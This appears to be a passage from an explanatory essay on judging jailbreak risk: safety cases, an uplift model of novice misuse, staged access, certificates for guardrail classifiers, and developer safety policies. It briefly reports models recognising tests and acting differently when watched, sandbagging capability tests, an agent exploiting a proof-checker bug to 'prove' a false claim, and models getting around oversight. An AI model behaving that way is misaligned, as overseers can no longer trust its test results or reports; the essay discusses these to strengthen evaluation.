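To apply the rule, someone has to estimate the number of attempts and the harm per success as well as the success rate, and show that the tested attacks resemble real ones. A safety case sets out these claims with the evidence for each. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

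*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. If it can, the developer must instead argue that safeguards will prevent people from misusing those capabilities. This is called a control case, and it is the kind for which jailbreak tests mainly matter.

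Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a detailed control case for an imaginary developer. Its assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't increase the expected harm by more than a stated limit. In plain words, the case needs all of these claims:

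- The assistant can increase this type of risk only by helping novices along one known route.
- The requests in the test are representative of what those novices would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in the product.
- The testers are more capable than the novices, on average, and have at least as many resources and good reason to try hard.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
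- The calculation that turns test results into risk errs on the side of caution.
- The developer will notice a rising risk and correct it within a month.
- The risk forecast for a month ahead is below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

The red team's results contribute directly to the risk forecast, while the other claims depend mostly on expert judgement and the developer's promises. If any claim fails, a clean test result no longer supports the conclusion.

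### From testers' hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues measure how long testers need to get answers to a set of harmful requests, instead of counting successful attempts. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds to their total the time needed to get new accounts, which a separate team measures.

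The developer then uses an "uplift model" to estimate how many people would give up because of the extra time. Suppose 100 novices a year try to build a weapon with the assistant's help. Each needs answers to 100 harmful requests, which takes 20 days at five requests a day, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. If 50 of the novices would persist for 20 days, an assistant without safeguards leads to five successes a year.

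Now suppose getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. If only five novices would persist for 80 days, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5. The developer subtracts the number expected if the assistant didn't exist, say 0.2, and multiplies the remaining 0.3 by the damage from one success.

The answer depends heavily on how patient novices are. If ten of them would persist for 80 days, the increase due to the assistant is 0.8 successes a year instead of 0.3. The red team can't measure this, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate it. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

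The imaginary developer also makes three promises. It won't release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. It will keep testing after release, and its testers will look for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the forecast risk is about to exceed the limit, it will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to use what they learned. They assumed the jailbreak would not change how often people try to cause harm, but a widely publicised one might well attract more people, which would leave the developer less time. They also accept that a month would be too long if someone could cause the harm within days, and leave such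 cases as an open problem.

Some of the evidence in the example is now out of date. To support the claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Models have since become better at recognising tests, so a developer would now need new evidence for this claim. In a safety case, the developer states the claim explicitly, so critics can see that it has lost its support. A developer who reports only an attack success rate makes the same assumption without stating it.

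### Staged access, monitoring and repair

A developer can also reduce the expected harm by staging access, so that only a small group can use the model at first. If the model with knowledge of weapons went to one user in 100, and attackers were as common among those users as among everyone else, there would be 100 attempts a year instead of 10,000. The expected harm at the bound would fall from $100 million to $1 million, which is just at the limit.

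Developers can reduce the risk further by choosing trustworthy users for the first stage, but they then learn less about attackers. If a thousand verified hospital researchers use a model for six months without incident, this may only show that none of them tried to misuse it. Developers could also admit skilled red teamers to this stage and pay them to attack the complete product, including its identity checks and account bans.

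Fixing a model after release works well when harm is small or slow. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and the developer needs two days to fix it. At 10,000 attempts a year, about 55 attempts would occur in those two days, and about 27 would succeed. Those successes would cause about $1,400 of harm with the shopping assistant, but about $270 million of expected harm with the weapons model, where they would carry a nearly 3% chance of the disaster.

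The two-day repair could still prevent much of this harm if an attacker needs many more answers over several weeks, as in Clymer and colleagues' example. It would do little if one answer is enough, because the developer can't take back information the attacker already has. The developer also can't repair copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded.

People other than the developer can reduce the harm that follows a successful jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues mention strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, partly by using AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In the rule, this lowers the average harm per success. But the developer usually doesn't control the infrastructure, so the developer should count this reduction only after the work is done.

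### What a certificate for a classifier proves

A formal certificate is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to produce certificates for guardrail classifiers, which screen messages for harmful content. They could not define the set of all harmful messages mathematically, so they worked with the numbers the classifier computes just before its decision.

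These numbers form a list x. The final layer multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues ran known toxic messages through the classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

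z = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + min(w₂l₂, w₂u₂) + … + b

where each w is a weight, and l and u are the smallest and largest values of that number in the box. If even this total gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

For example, suppose two numbers have weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest total is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of about 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box passes. If the second number could be as high as 3, the lowest total would be 2 − 3 = −1 and the score about 0.27, so the box would fail.

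The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic messages. No classifier received a certificate, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones, and they conclude that all three have provable safety holes. However, some of the toxic messages used to build the boxes scored far below the threshold, between 0.002 and 0.070. One such message inside a box makes the box fail, and an ordinary test on the same messages would have found it.

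They also tried a weaker certificate, which fits a smooth probability distribution to the numbers representing the toxic messages and calculates how much of that distribution the classifier would flag. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's result to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless messages in a separate test.

Even a perfect result would cover very little of what an attacker can do. The certificate applies only to the final layer, so it gives no guarantee about how the rest of the classifier turns a text into numbers. An attacker who rewords a toxic message may move it outside the certified region. The regions also came only from examples of toxic language, so they do not cover requests about weapons or self-harm. And the 80% is a share of a fitted distribution, not of the harmful messages people will send.

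Certificates are more promising for the ordinary software around a model. Kang and Kim point out that a sandbox contains a program only if every way out passes through its monitor. If the routes are few enough to list, someone can check them all. A developer might prove this way that an agent can't send a payment without a person's approval, and that would remain true no matter how someone jailbroke the model.

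Such a proof also depends on the program that checks it. Kang and Kim report that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several errors in 2026 that could make it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent exploited one of them to "prove" a false statement in two different ways. A developer who relies on a certificate should therefore check it with a second, independent program.

### How developers decide now

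Leading developers have written policies for these decisions. The evaluator METR proposed the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies provide for tests during training and before and after deployment, and they let developers revise the rules as they learn more.

Under these policies, a worrying result often leads a developer to strengthen safeguards instead of cancelling the release. According to Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic said in early 2025 that its next model might well need the protections of its AI Safety Level 3. That May, Anthropic activated them and released the model. The capability tests determined which safeguards the model needed, and the release then depended on whether those safeguards were good enough, which is the same step from an inability case to a control case.

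OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to define and manage the most serious risks. In May 2026, it also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document applies to released models and, in some cases, to models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Internal use matters because a company can cause harm with a model before releasing it, as the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated.

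The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to set an acceptable level of systemic risk in advance, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge that it stays within that level. This has the form of the expected-harm rule, but the code leaves much of the choice of level to the developer, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

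Written policies can also fall behind the models they cover. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, that its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them. It tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

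### Whether a failed test justifies refusal

OpenAI had good reason to pause even though it did not know how often such an incident would happen again. A single failure can disprove a guarantee, but passing tests can never prove one, which suggests that tests can justify holding a model back more easily than releasing it.

Whether a test result supports release depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. If 20 of the 3,000 attacks on each of the two models had succeeded (about 0.67%), the expected harm from the weapons model would be about $670 million a year, and about $400 million even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. That would be a strong case against release. For the shopping assistant, the same result would mean about $3,300 a year, which is below its limit of $10,000, so the developer could reasonably release it with known weaknesses and fix them later.

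A universal jailbreak is a special case because anyone with a copy can use it. So the rate at which testers found it is a poor predictor of how often it would succeed once published. If a model could help cause a catastrophe, finding a universal jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities is enough reason to delay the release until the developer has fixed the weakness and other people have attacked the repaired system.

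Failed tests can also be misleading, because the judge may raise false alarms or the model may behave worse in tests than in real use. The developer should therefore confirm an alarming result before abandoning a model. It can usually do this while the model is on hold, and a few weeks' delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Delay still does harm if people need the model, for example to find security flaws before attackers do.

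### Release and repair, or stronger assurance first

Kang and Kim argue that developers need stronger assurance than testing provides, at least for systems that contain an agent, and should build such systems so that their safety can be proved before deployment. When a search for weaknesses finds none, the developer relies on that result and puts other people at risk, whereas a mathematician who fails to find a proof loses only time. They use the term "lucky guesser" for a system that has passed every test but has not been proved safe.

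People who accept tested, reversible releases can answer that nobody has defined harm precisely enough to prove that a language model won't cause it, so requiring such a proof would rule out every release, even the shopping assistant's. They can add that real users and attackers try things no tester would think of, so a cautious release may be the only way to find some weaknesses. If the developer can withdraw the model quickly, each mistake is small and helps improve the next version. Those are the conditions under which Schurz's guarantee is useful.

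The argument is convincing for the shopping assistant but much weaker for a model that could help cause a disaster. The public would bear the risk while the developer learned, and few people would have agreed to it. The developer may also be reluctant to keep its promise to withdraw the model if it is losing customers to competitors. A regulator or outside auditor with the power to require withdrawal would make the promise more credible, though neither could undo harm already done.

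People who want stronger assurance could accept a safety case instead of a proof about the whole model. The safety case would have to show that the most serious harm requires several independent safeguards to fail, and include proofs for the parts where proof is possible. They could also ask for large safety margins, such as an upper bound on expected harm that is a tenth of the limit. Those who favor ordinary testing could accept these demands for dangerous capabilities and keep ordinary testing for everything else.

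Both sides should prefer a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, because a jailbreak would then have little to reveal. A developer might remove certain texts from the training data to produce such a model. It would still need tests to show that the model is incapable, and a model could sandbag by deliberately doing badly on them. The developer can make this harder by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task before testing it. If the copy still can't do the task after a serious effort to train it, that is better evidence of incapability than a refusal or a low score from the original.
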